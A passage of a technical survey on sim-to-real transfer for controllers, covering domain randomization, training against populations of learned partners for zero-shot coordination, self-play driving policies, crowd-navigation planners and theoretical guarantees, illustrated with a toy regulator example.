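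Rizvi and Tomar compared estimating a system's parameters with training over a wide range of them, using a simulated pendulum of unknown mass and length. Higher scores were better. A policy trained on a wrong initial guess scored −771, and one trained over a wide range that contained the true values scored −749. After ten measurement runs, a policy trained on the estimated values alone scored −344. Training over a range that covers the real system therefore does not guarantee good performance, because one policy may not perform well across the whole range. Once measurements were available, training over a range around the estimated values instead of on those values alone lowered the score.

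This is good evidence for measuring first when the simulator has the right equation and few unknowns. However, a pendulum has no neighboring controllers, and Rizvi and Tomar expect wide ranges to be more useful when the equation is wrong.

### Data from neighbors that were reacting to another controller

A pendulum's mass stays the same whatever controls it. A neighbor's measured reactions may depend on which controller was beside it at the time.

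Suppose a neighboring regulator uses a gain of 0.8 for errors below 1 and a gain of 1.9 for larger errors. Alone, it is stable at both gains. If the previous controller never let an error reach 1, the recordings contain only the gain of 0.8. A range fitted to them might run from 0.7 to 0.9, and the learner would settle on k = 0.2. If a disturbance then pushes the error to 2, with both regulators acting, the error goes to −2.2, then 2.42, and keeps growing. More recordings of the previous controller would narrow the fitted range without revealing the second gain.

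Driving data have the same limitation. The motorway recordings that Jiang and colleagues used show how drivers react to other human drivers, so a parameter range fitted to those recordings may not describe how the same drivers respond to an automated car that leaves long gaps or brakes at unusual moments.

SimOpt and BayRn reduce this problem because they collect new data with the policy they are training, so the neighbors in those data are reacting to something close to the final controller. But an unfinished policy then has to run beside real neighbors. DROPO avoids that risk by using existing recordings, but these may come from a different controller.

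### Errors that no parameter can fix

Randomizing parameters over a wide enough range can cover a parameter error, where only the numbers in the neighbor's rule are wrong, but not a structural error, where the rule itself is wrong. Because the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) responds only to the car ahead, no draw of its six parameters will make a simulated driver slow down when a car in the next lane drifts toward the line.

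Delay has a similar effect in the regulator example. The learner with k = 0.4 trained beside neighbors that reacted immediately and had gains from 0 to 1.2, and it removes errors within ten steps beside any such neighbor. Beside the neighbor described earlier, which has a gain of 0.8 but reacts one step late, the error oscillates for about 40 steps.

The solution is to add the missing effect to the rule and then randomize it too. With the neighbor's delay included in φ, a learner with memory can discover a better rule. Against this neighbor, it could use

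u = −x + 0.8 × (previous x)

The second term cancels the neighbor's late correction, and the error disappears in one step. Adding the delay turns a structural error into a parameter error, but the engineer will add it only if they suspect there is a delay.

*Sim2Signal* contains a realistic case of an omitted effect. Its test drivers took 0.25 to 0.75 seconds longer to start moving than those in the original simulator, but the five randomized parameters didn't include this startup delay. Al Rafi and colleagues didn't test how much of the remaining loss the delay caused. Randomizing other parameters, such as acceleration, might partly compensate for the omission, since slower acceleration also makes a queue of cars take longer to clear.

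Some simulators randomize which rule a neighbor follows as well as the rule's parameters. At the start of each episode, *TerraZero* assigns some cars to the learned policy, some to recorded motion and some to the IDM. Distelzweig and colleagues use a neural network to drive the surrounding cars and randomize its goals by drawing ten reward weights for each car. The network receives these weights as input, so it can produce many driving styles, but only those that some combination of the weights would reward. It also observes up to 31 nearby road users, so it can react to a car in the next lane.

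### Software agents and failing services

In *AgentRobustBench*, the neighbors are the outside services that a language-model agent calls, such as a weather database or a payment system. The benchmark has 199 tasks and 22 kinds of disturbance, each based on a documented failure or an earlier study:

| Group | Examples | Typical drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observation (4 kinds) | Typing errors, reworded requests | Under 5 points |
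| Action (6 kinds) | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 points |
| Reward (6 kinds) | Misleading descriptions of a tool's cost or speed | About 40 points |
| Transition (6 kinds) | Timeouts, rate limits, server errors | About 30 points |

The drops are averages over 21 models, all of them small or old by late 2026, so they may not apply to current ones.

None of the disturbances adapts to the agent, so these services are closer to a replayed car than to a reactive one. In the first three groups, the benchmark changes the text before the agent starts. In the transition group, the agent's first call always returns a preset error, regardless of which tool it called or how. The agent then gets another turn and earns full credit if it calls the correct tool.

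This matters most for rate limits. A real service refuses requests because it has received too many, so an agent that retries immediately can prolong the problem, whereas in the benchmark retrying immediately is the best response.

The researchers also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 4,000 examples disturbed in the first three ways. Its accuracy on disturbed tasks rose from 40.4% to 46.3%, with almost no change on clean ones. The drop caused by service errors also shrank, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, although the training examples included none.

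*AgentRobustBench* attributes this to persistence. Failures after a service error fell from 808 to 702, and the share of failures in which the model gave up without another call fell from 47% to 34%. Persistence helps when the error goes away after one call. But if a service is already overloaded, many persistent agents could keep it overloaded, and a benchmark with preset errors can't detect that.

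## Training against populations of learned partners

Randomizing a rule's parameters gives the learner many versions of one kind of neighbor. A partner population instead consists of different policies, which can vary in ways that no single parameter describes. Researchers developed training with such populations for zero-shot coordination, which means working with unfamiliar partners. They have tested it mostly in cooperative games, where all players receive the same reward.

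### Private conventions

Suppose two regulators train together as separate policies, not as copies of one policy. Any two gains that add up to 1 give a pole of 0, so the pair removes an error in one step. One training run might end with the first regulator doing all the correcting, and another with the second doing all of it. In the table, a pair scores 1 if it removes errors and 0 if it doesn't.

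| | Second regulator idle (gain 0) | Second regulator corrects (gain 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **First regulator corrects (gain 1)** | 1 point (pole 0) | 0 points (pole −1) |
| **First regulator idle (gain 0)** | 0 points (pole 1) | 1 point (pole 0) |

Both runs end with a perfect score, and the task favors neither arrangement. But if an engineer installs the first regulator from one run beside the second from the other, the pair fails. Either both correct the error and it keeps flipping sign, or neither does and it stays the same.

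Each arrangement is a convention, an arbitrary choice that works only if the partner has made the matching choice. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a signaling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number from the letter. Any code that gives each number its own letter works, and there are 24 such codes. A Bob who trained with one Alice will misread an Alice who uses a different code.

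To detect private conventions, researchers compare a policy's self-play score, earned with partners from its own training run, with its cross-play score, earned with partners from other runs. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for a game where four agents start in the center of a small grid and must each reach a different goal. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with partners from their own run but only 77 with partners from other runs.

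### The two-stage recipe

The usual remedy has two stages. Researchers first build a population of K partner policies, π₁ to π_K, and freeze them. They then train one learner to maximize its average reward across the population:

(1/K) × [J(θ, π₁) + … + J(θ, π_K)]

Here θ denotes the learner's weights, and J(θ, π₁) is the total reward that the learner and partner π₁ earn together. Maximizing the average of this reward over the partners gives a best response to the population. Domain randomization maximizes the same kind of average, but over physical parameters instead of partners.

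In the regulator example, a population could contain one idle neighbor and one neighbor with a gain of 1. The learner's best single fixed gain is then k = 0.5, which gives a pole of 0.5 or −0.5. An error falls below 1% of its original size in seven steps beside either neighbor, while a matched pair would need only one step.

A learner can perform well on average and still fail completely with one partner. Some methods therefore choose difficult partners more often. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) rank the partners by how well the learner does with them, from best to worst, and choose each with probability proportional to its rank. With four partners, the most difficult one appears in 40% of episodes and the easiest in 10%.

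### Methods from before 2025

The simplest way to build a population is to repeat self-play training with different random seeds, the numbers that set the network's initial weights and other random choices. However, this method doesn't train the policies to differ from one another. Teiletche and colleagues trained five populations of four policies each on a game in which two agents must meet at one of four landmarks. On average, a population covered 2.8 landmarks, and in one population all four policies chose the same one. Four policies that each picked a landmark at random would cover about 2.7 on average, so chance alone can explain why the populations missed some landmarks.

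Between 2021 and 2024, researchers developed several ways to add variety:

| Method | Year | Source of variety |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 2021 | Different seeds, plus earlier and less skilled versions of each policy |
| Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training (MEP) | 2021 | A bonus for varied actions across the population |
| TrajeDi | 2021 | A bonus for different sequences of states and actions |
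| HSP | 2023 | Random rewards for subtasks, such as picking up an onion |
| CoMeDi | 2023 | A penalty for working well with earlier members of the population |
| GAMMA | 2024 | A generative network that can produce any number of new partners |

Bonuses and penalties meant to make partners differ can have side effects. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) uses a bonus equal to the entropy, or unpredictability, of the population's average policy. Suppose one partner always turns left and another always turns right. Their average policy is an even split, which earns the full bonus. But two identical partners that each turn left or right with equal probability have the same average policy and earn the same bonus.

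CoMeDi's penalty could teach a new policy to fail on purpose whenever it plays with an earlier member. To prevent this, the method starts some episodes with the new policy and an earlier member, then replaces the earlier member with a copy of the new policy. The new policy is rewarded for how well the two copies score from that point on, so sabotaging the game before the switch would lower its own reward.

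### PopGen and the number of partners

Teiletche and colleagues' system, PopGen, uses a language model to create the partners. The model writes descriptions of different ways to play a game, selects the best ones and turns each into a short program. The same model then checks recordings of each program's play against its description. If the behavior doesn't match, a second model suggests changes and the first revises the program.

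The team tested PopGen on four games, including a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks fetch onions, fill a pot and serve soup. Each game had four test partners, all hand-written programs not used in training. Learners trained with PopGen had the highest average reward in all four games. The table shows the Overcooked results.

| Training population | Average reward | Reward with the worst test partner |
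|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 120.9 | 31.2 |
| CoMeDi | 86.3 | 11.2 |
| Self-play with different seeds | 63.4 | 0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 40.5 | 0 |
| MEP | 33.8 | 2.3 |

The zero scores come from roles that were missing in training. The self-play partners mostly fetched onions and filled the pot, so a learner that trained with them rarely had to do either. When it was paired with a test partner that only served soup, neither agent filled the pot.

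Most of PopGen's average advantage over CoMeDi comes from one test partner, which filled and started the pot but never served. With that partner, PopGen's learner earned a reward of 341 and CoMeDi's earned 81. With the two partners that only served, CoMeDi's learner earned more than twice as much as PopGen's. PopGen's worst-partner reward also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 44.6. The self-play partners almost never delivered a soup, so they were weak as well as similar to one another, and the comparison with them may overstate the benefit of variety.

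A separate experiment better isolates the effect of the number of distinct partners. The training pool always held eight partners, but the number of distinct programs ranged from one to eight, with duplicates filling the remaining places. With one or two distinct programs, every learner earned almost nothing with at least one test partner. With three or more, the reward with the worst test partner rose sharply, reaching an average of up to 39. Adding a fourth program raised the average reward by 34%, but further programs made little difference, probably because Overcooked has only a few roles and four programs can cover most of them.

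### State-Blocked Coordination

Kang and colleagues create variety by making parts of the game costly. In State-Blocked Coordination, which they presented in May 2026, a partner policy loses reward for approaching a randomly chosen state of the game, such as a cook standing in a certain spot:

partner's reward = normal reward − α / (distance to the blocked state + ε)

The constant α sets the size of the penalty, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. The partner network receives the blocked state as an input, so it can act as many partners, each with its own detour. The learner, which doesn't receive this input, trains with these partners half the time and with copies of itself the other half.

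In the game with four goals, State-Blocked Coordination scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play. The next best cross-play score was 236, from Fictitious Co-Play. On Counter Circuit, a difficult Overcooked kitchen, State-Blocked Coordination scored 168 in cross-play, compared with 107 for Fictitious Co-Play and 32 for ordinary self-play. It also scored highest in all five kitchens when 40 people played with the agents. Kang and colleagues tuned the method's settings separately for each game, which may account for some of its lead.

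The method works less well when partners become too impaired. If the software blocks a spot that the partner needs, such as the place to pick up a plate, the partner can hardly play. The full method therefore chooses such states less often as training goes on. Choosing all states equally often lowered the cross-play score on Counter Circuit from 168 to 119. Removing the blocked partners lowered it to 38.

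### Varying partners and environments together

Most of this research trains and tests the learner in the same environment. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use Overcooked, and reports that almost all of them vary only the partner. A controller deployed outside its simulator, however, has to handle unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar physics at the same time.

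Cross Environment Co-Play, a method from November 2026, varies both the partners and the kitchens. Each partner trains by self-play in many randomly generated kitchens. The population includes early, middle and late versions of each partner, as in Fictitious Co-Play. The learner then trains with these partners, again in random kitchens. It must also predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating the partner's move.

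Zhang and colleagues first tested Cross Environment Co-Play on a foraging game in which two agents must both go to the same goal, out of two, and stay there. Policies trained with goals in fixed places failed when the goals moved, even if they had trained with a population of partners. Self-play with varied goals handled new locations, but when the partners were also new, it scored only about half as much as Cross Environment Co-Play.

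Cross Environment Co-Play had the highest average cross-play reward in Overcooked's five standard kitchens, even though it never trained in them and the older population methods did. It also earned the most with 73 human participants in two of these kitchens, and they rated it the most adaptable. These results are strong evidence that varying both partners and environments is useful, but the method uses a lot of computing. Each agent trained for 3 billion steps, 100 times as many as State-Blocked Coordination used. Neither study tested the other's method.

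Partner variety can't fully explain the result. Cross Environment Co-Play's population scored 0.30 on a measure of how much partners' actions differ in the same situation. That is about the same as Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31 and well below CoMeDi's 0.43. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered the cross-play reward, so how the learner trains also matters.

### When more diversity doesn't help

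Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the most diverse population can produce the worst learner (*On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*). They built a population with quality-diversity search, which looks for good solutions of many different kinds. The search divided Overcooked teams into 1,000 categories by how many onions and dishes they picked up and how many ingredients they put in the pot, then tried to find the best team for each category.

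They compared the result with four older kinds of population in six kitchens, using unfamiliar test partners from *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

| Training population | Variety of subtasks | Variety of skill | Reward lost after a partner swap | Score with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | 10.34 | 4.77 | −8.55 | 0.24 |
| HSP | 8.61 | 14.32 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
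| Fictitious Co-Play | 7.46 | 16.36 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| TrajeDi | 7.24 | 16.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| MEP | 6.65 | 16.97 | 9.82 | 0.47 |

Hedayatian and colleagues tested their explanation by swapping the learner's partner for another from the training population halfway through an episode. A learner that has adjusted to its first partner should do worse after the swap, while one that ignores its partner should do about as well as before. The learner trained with the quality-diversity population did slightly better on average after the swap. They conclude that this population didn't teach the learner to model its partners, and that such modeling predicts success with unfamiliar partners better than the population's diversity does.

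The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Across the five populations, the rank correlation between the swap loss and the score with new partners is 0.7, and about 12% of random orderings of five items would produce a correlation at least that high. A learner that earns little also has little to lose from a swap, so a small loss could be a result of poor play rather than its cause.

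The quality-diversity population was also unusual in that all its partners started from the same player, because the search changed only the last layer of a network that had already learned to play. They varied much less in skill than the partners in the other populations did. The rank correlation between subtask variety and the score with new partners is −0.4 across all five populations, but 0.2 without the quality-diversity population. Among the other four, HSP had both the most varied subtasks and the best score.

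PopGen's experiment is better evidence about the effect of partner variety, because it varied the number of distinct partners but kept the method the same. But it covers only one kitchen and at most eight partners. Its test partners also had sharply divided roles, such as only serving or only filling the pot, which favors a population that covers every role.

The two findings can both be right. A varied population rewards adaptation, but training doesn't always produce a learner that adapts. Ni and colleagues argue that as a population grows, a single learner tends to converge on one compromise that works fairly well with everyone. In their signaling game, such a learner had difficulty making use of a larger population. In Overcooked, its reward rose as the population grew from 5 to 75 partners, but reward rose more for a method that identifies the type of partner and switches to a matching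 policy.

The regulator with k = 0.5 is a compromise of this kind. It needs seven steps beside either neighbor, although it could identify the neighbor after the first step, when an error of 1 becomes 0.5 if the neighbor is idle and −0.5 if the neighbor is correcting. A learner with memory could then switch to a gain of 1 beside the idle neighbor or 0 beside the correcting one, and the error would be gone after the second step. Training against the same population can therefore produce a controller that removes errors slowly or quickly, depending on whether it uses what it observes.

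### One driving policy with many personalities

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy that controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in a driving simulator called Gigaflow, with up to 150 of them on a map. This one policy behaves like a varied population because each road user receives its own random reward weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and driving smoothly. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic.

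The policy receives its own weights as an input but not those of other road users. It can observe how they move but must act without knowing their goals or style. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometers in under ten days on eight graphics processors and used no recordings of human driving.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three driving benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best specialized systems on all three. In nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. By the team's analysis, nine were unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor errors, four involved pedestrians who walked into the car, and two happened because other vehicles ran red lights. In Waymax, a simulator based on recordings from Waymo's cars, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the team considered only five avoidable and the policy's fault.

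This is good evidence that a policy trained only with versions of itself can drive among cars that follow other rules, but weaker evidence that it can drive among humans. The surrounding cars in nuPlan and Waymax followed versions of the IDM, and those in CARLA, the third benchmark, followed other hand-written rules, although the abstract describes the policy as driving "amidst human drivers". The policy's best-known figure, an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from traffic made up of its own copies.

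*SHRED* (2026) points out that all of Gigaflow's road users share the same basic motion model and the same method of choosing goals, so most of the variety comes from the random inputs. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies can drift from human habits and become hard for people to coordinate with, so it adds a reward for driving like a model of human behavior.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar method with networks about a tenth the size, on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The random weights did change how the cars drove. Cars with a collision penalty in the lowest tenth of the range were involved in 49% of collisions between vehicles, although only about 19% of pairs of cars include such a car.

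Sisask and colleagues' policy did worse than Gigaflow's on both benchmarks they used. In Waymax, the better of their two networks collided in 2.20% of scenarios, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. They attribute this partly to the policy relying too much on other cars to cooperate. In CARLA, for example, their car sometimes pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car. Both cars braked, but neither did anything to clear the way.

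Copies of the policy also seem to have developed their own convention about who goes first. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a yield line, with their policy driving both. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the yield lines changed the outcome in only one case. The reward didn't include right of way, so the copies settled it their own way. A human driver on the side road would normally wait too, which could leave both cars stopped.

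Sisask and colleagues also randomly varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration, by up to 10% in either direction, and did not give the policy these values. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently from those in the training simulator.

### From games to control loops

Apart from the driving studies, nearly all of this evidence comes from games, usually with one partner at a time. None of these studies tests a learner in a feedback loop that can become unstable. The worst result of a mismatch in Overcooked is that no soup gets served, whereas two mismatched regulators can make an error grow until equipment shuts down or breaks.

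This difference affects which partners belong in the population. PopGen selects for realistic behavior, and State-Blocked Coordination avoids partners that can hardly do the task, which in a game keeps the learner from adapting to nonsensical behavior. In a control loop, the same filtering could exclude a rare partner that is hard to work with but determines whether the loop is stable.

Self-play can also leave out such neighbors entirely. If pairs of regulators train together until they remove errors in one step, their gains add up to 1, so neither gain is above 1 unless one of them pushes in the wrong direction. This is true however many seeds the engineer tries. A learner with k = 0.5 does well beside all of these partners, but, as with the regulator that trained beside a copy, the error grows if the neighbor's gain is above 1.5.

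Learned partners also inherit the simulator's omissions. For example, if every simulated regulator receives the current measurement, no partner in the population will react late. If the learner with k = 0.5 then ran beside a real neighbor that had a gain of 1 and reacted one step late, the error would oscillate forever.

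## How wide randomization trades performance for robustness

If engineers worry that the training population leaves out some neighbors, they can simulate a wider range of them. The learner then stays stable beside more neighbors. But one policy has to suit the whole range, so it may do less well beside each neighbor than a policy trained for that neighbor alone.

### The safest gain for a range of neighbors

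Suppose the neighboring regulator's gain can lie anywhere from 0 to K. The learner's pole is 1 − k beside an idle neighbor and 1 − k − K beside the strongest one. Raising k brings the first closer to zero and pushes the second further away, so the safest fixed gain makes the two equal in size:

1 − k = −(1 − k − K), which gives k = 1 − K/2

The worst pole then has size K/2.

| Largest neighbor gain K | Safest learner gain k | Size of worst pole | Steps to bring an error below 1% with no neighbor present |
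|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 44 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Never |

The time to remove an error grows faster than the range. Raising K from 1.2 to 1.8 widens the range by half but more than quadruples that time. At K = 2 and above, no fixed gain is stable beside every neighbor. The learner corrects errors more slowly even if it never meets the strong neighbors. Similarly, the merging policy that Lin and colleagues trained in randomized traffic failed more often in ordinary traffic than the policy trained there.

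### Average, worst-case and tail objectives

Domain randomization usually minimizes the average cost, while robust control minimizes the worst-case cost. If the simulator draws the neighbor's gain uniformly between 0 and K, both methods give k = 1 − K/2 because the distribution is symmetric. They give different values of k when the dangerous neighbors are rare.

Suppose 99% of neighbors have a gain of 0 and 1% have a gain of 1.5. An episode starts with an error of 1, and its cost is the sum of the squared errors over the next five steps. With a pole of p, that cost is

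C(p) = p² + p⁴ + p⁶ + p⁸ + p¹⁰

and the average cost is 0.99 C(1 − k) + 0.01 C(−0.5 − k). Any gain between 0 and 0.5 is stable beside both kinds of neighbor, but the average is lowest at about k = 0.66. That leaves a pole of −1.16 beside the rare neighbor, so the error grows.

| Objective | Gain k | Pole beside common neighbor | Pole beside rare neighbor | Cost beside common neighbor | Cost beside rare neighbor |
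|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.66 | 0.34 | −1.16 | 0.13 | 13.3 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.94 | 0.46 | 3.5 |
| Worst case | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The problem arises partly because the episode is short. Over five steps, an unstable loop adds a penalty of only 13.3, which has little effect on the average when weighted by 1%. With episodes of 13 steps or more, the error grows large enough to push the gain with the best average score below 0.5. Scoring the learner separately beside each kind of neighbor would also reveal the problem, which the average score does not show.

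The middle row uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction ε of cases. This compromise protects the learner only if ε is small enough. Here, the loop is stable beside the rare neighbor when ε is below about 18%. At ε = 50%, the best gain is about 0.60, and the loop is still unstable there.

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) turned this objective into a training method. Each round draws a batch of simulators, runs the policy once in each, and updates the policy using only the episodes with the lowest rewards. Training was unstable when ε was small from the start, probably because few of the episodes used for updates were successful. The team therefore used all the episodes at first and only the worst ones later. A batch can also miss rare neighbors, since 100 draws have a 37% chance of including none of the 1% in the example.

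Another intermediate objective is the entropic risk, (1/t) log E[exp(tJ)], where J is the cost and E is the average over the draws. It approaches the average cost as t goes to zero and the worst-case cost as t grows. In *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) successfully used it to train a controller for a simulated pendulum, but they have no proof that training always converges.

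### Measured costs of wide ranges

The cleanest way to measure how much performance wide randomization sacrifices is to compare a policy that has to guess the simulator's parameters with one that receives them as inputs. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on a simulated pendulum, varying gravity, length and mass between 0.1 and 2 times their standard values. Scores closer to zero are better.

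| What varies | Policy that sees only the current state | Policy that also receives the true parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | −175 | −148 |
| Length | −348 | −160 |
| Gravity, length and mass | −575 | −384 |

Varying the mass reduced performance only slightly, while varying the length more than doubled the penalty. The performance lost by randomizing over a range therefore depends on how much the right action changes across it, as well as on its width.

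Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum experiments, which compared measuring a system with randomizing it, also show that the performance loss grows as the randomization range widens. After at least five measurement runs, training over a range of 20% either side of the estimated values lowered the score by about 18 to 35 points compared with training on the estimates alone, and a range of 50% lowered it by 165 to 198. Without any measurements, a wide range helped significantly only when the initial guess was far from the truth. Some of the loss at 50% may come from too little training, or from extreme draws in which the motor could barely move the pendulum.

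*EPOpt* is a counterexample. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained policies for a simulated one-legged hopping robot with varying torso masses and ε = 10%. Policies trained on a single mass fell over when the mass changed slightly. The randomized policy worked across the whole range and did almost as well at each mass as a specialist. Wide randomization can therefore sacrifice very little performance when one way of acting suits every draw. The regulator is the opposite case, because each neighbor gain requires a different learner gain. None of these experiments includes a neighboring controller, so their figures don't show how much randomizing one would reduce performance.

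### Planners that expect nobody to make room

A wide range makes a learner cautious by including difficult neighbors. A planner can also become too cautious because its model omits neighbors' helpful behavior. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the "freezing robot" problem for robots moving through crowds. Once the crowd is dense enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

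One explanation for why robots freeze in crowds was uncertainty. If the planner predicts each person separately, the area where each person might be grows with time, until the areas together block every path. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that the robot can freeze even with perfect predictions of each person. If three people, each half a meter wide, walk evenly spaced side by side down a corridor three meters wide, they leave four gaps of less than 40 centimeters, and a robot 60 centimeters wide can't pass. If they move closer together and leave three gaps of 20 centimeters, the fourth is 90 centimeters wide and the robot fits. That path opens only because people react to the robot, so a forecast that ignores the robot can't include it.

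Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a busy university dining hall. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best planner, which predicted how people and the robot would cooperate to avoid each other. The extra caution therefore made the robot less safe. In one run, it hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

The same problem could affect learned controllers. Replayed pedestrians never step aside in response to the policy being trained. Randomizing their speeds and paths would add uncertainty without adding cooperation, so a wider range might make freezing worse. In the regulator example, ignoring the neighbor's reaction instead makes the learner correct too hard. A missing reaction leads to too much caution if the real reaction makes room for the learner's action, and too little if it adds to that action.

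Later work has responded in two ways. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) follows Trautman in treating a model of joint collision avoidance as a requirement for dense crowds. *Frozone* (2020) instead aims to make robots freeze less often without assuming that people cooperate, and only in crowds of up to one person per square meter. It acknowledges that freezing is difficult to avoid entirely in denser crowds unless people help.

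In driving, *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) predicts other cars' reactions separately for each of several possible maneuvers, such as merging early or late. The planner then adjusts each maneuver slightly and picks the best. It doesn't recompute the reactions after these adjustments, on the assumption that other drivers respond to the general intention rather than the exact path. The method set new records on nuPlan and interPlan, with the largest gains in interactive scenes. Previously, the best nuPlan planners that considered other cars assumed constant speeds, so modeling reactions had not automatically improved performance.

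Expecting neighbors to cooperate is also dangerous, as Sisask and colleagues showed with overtaking cars trained by self-play. A simulator therefore needs a realistic mix of neighbors that yield and neighbors that don't.

### What the theory guarantees

The main theoretical results measure how much reward a randomized policy loses compared with the best policy for the real system. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues consider M simulators, one of which matches the real system exactly. The software draws one per episode, each episode lasts H steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The policy can use its whole history, and the theory assumes that training finds the best such policy. The loss over an episode is then at most of the order of

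D √(M³ H log(MH))

where D limits the average time needed to get from any state to any other. Ignoring the logarithm, an episode four times as long doubles the total loss, so the loss per step halves. Longer episodes help because the policy has more time to use what it learns about the system.

The guarantee weakens as the number of simulators, M, grows, and quadrupling M multiplies the bound by about eight. Chen and colleagues also prove that for any policy there is a set of simulators where the loss is at least of the order of √(DMH), which only doubles when M quadruples. The worst-case loss lies between these two bounds. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, the loss grows with H only as a power of log H, because the policy can identify which simulator it is in.

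For a continuous range of parameters, the bound involves dividing by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real system. Doubling the width of one uniform range halves that probability and roughly doubles the bound, so doubling ten independent ranges would raise it about a thousandfold. The actual loss may be smaller than the bound, but adding many wide ranges "to be safe" can leave a policy with almost no guarantee.

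Chen and colleagues show that without the limit D, the loss can grow in proportion to H, which is as bad as possible. The limit matters for control loops because a mistake that shuts down the equipment for good may end the run before the learner can identify its neighbor.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study a narrower problem in which they can say more. In the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus noise, and the cost is quadratic in both. An engineer runs N experiments, estimates the system, and then designs a controller in one of three ways:

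- Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as the truth.
- Robust control considers every system consistent with the data and minimizes the largest loss among them.
- Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over those same systems.

With enough data, the loss from certainty equivalence, domain randomization and robust control falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the amount of data. Certainty equivalence and domain randomization reach the best possible rate, apart from a constant factor. The bound for robust control can be larger by a factor of up to the number of unknown parameters. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that planning for the worst case really does cause this gap, but they haven't proved it.

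Robust control is safer when data are scarce. In one example, an error grows by 5% per step without control, but the estimated growth is only 1%. A controller designed for the estimate leaves the error growing by about 0.8% per step, while a robust controller designed for a range that includes the true value stabilizes the system. In numerical tests, domain randomization also stabilized a system with less data than certainty equivalence needed, though the theory doesn't yet explain why.

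Domain randomization matches the best rate here only because its range narrows as data come in. One term in the bound is proportional to the variance of the draws, so doubling the range quadruples that term. The result therefore supports randomizing over what remains uncertain after measurement, but not keeping a wide range indefinitely.

The companion paper on policy gradients examines whether training finds the controller with the lowest average cost. The proof that it does requires the sampled systems to be extremely similar. In the regulator example, the neighbors' gains could differ by at most two millionths. Training tolerated much larger differences in the experiments, where they caused it to fail only when no single controller could stabilize all the systems.

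Both sets of results cover some neighbors that react. In the regulator example, the neighbor's gain changes the coefficient of x from 1 to 1 − k_n, so a range of gains gives a range of linear systems. Chen and colleagues' simulators can also include any neighbor whose action depends only on the state the learner observes. A neighbor that reacts one step late fits only if the state also includes the previous measurement. A neighbor that keeps learning changes the system during the episode, which the assumptions rule out unless the state also contains everything the neighbor has learned.

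The stricter requirement is that the randomization range must include the real system. Fujinami and colleagues leave the case where the model has the wrong form to future work. The theory can therefore be used to quantify the performance lost when a neighbor's gain is unknown, but not when the model uses the wrong rule for the neighbor.

### Narrower ranges and gradual widening

Measuring the neighbor can recover some of the performance lost to wide ranges, because the data may justify narrower ones. Suppose the data show that the neighbor's gain lies between 0.7 and 0.9, rather than between 0 and 1.8. The learner can then use k = 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the magnitude of its worst pole falls from 0.9 to 0.1. But if the data are misleading and the true gain is 1.8, the pole is −1 and errors never decay.

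Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) prove in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* that a distribution fitted to existing recordings closes in on the true parameters as the data grow, and that its spread goes to zero. The proof assumes that the simulator family includes the real system and that only the true parameters can reproduce the recorded behavior. Recordings made beside a gentle controller can violate the second assumption, as with the regulator described earlier that reacts more strongly to large errors.

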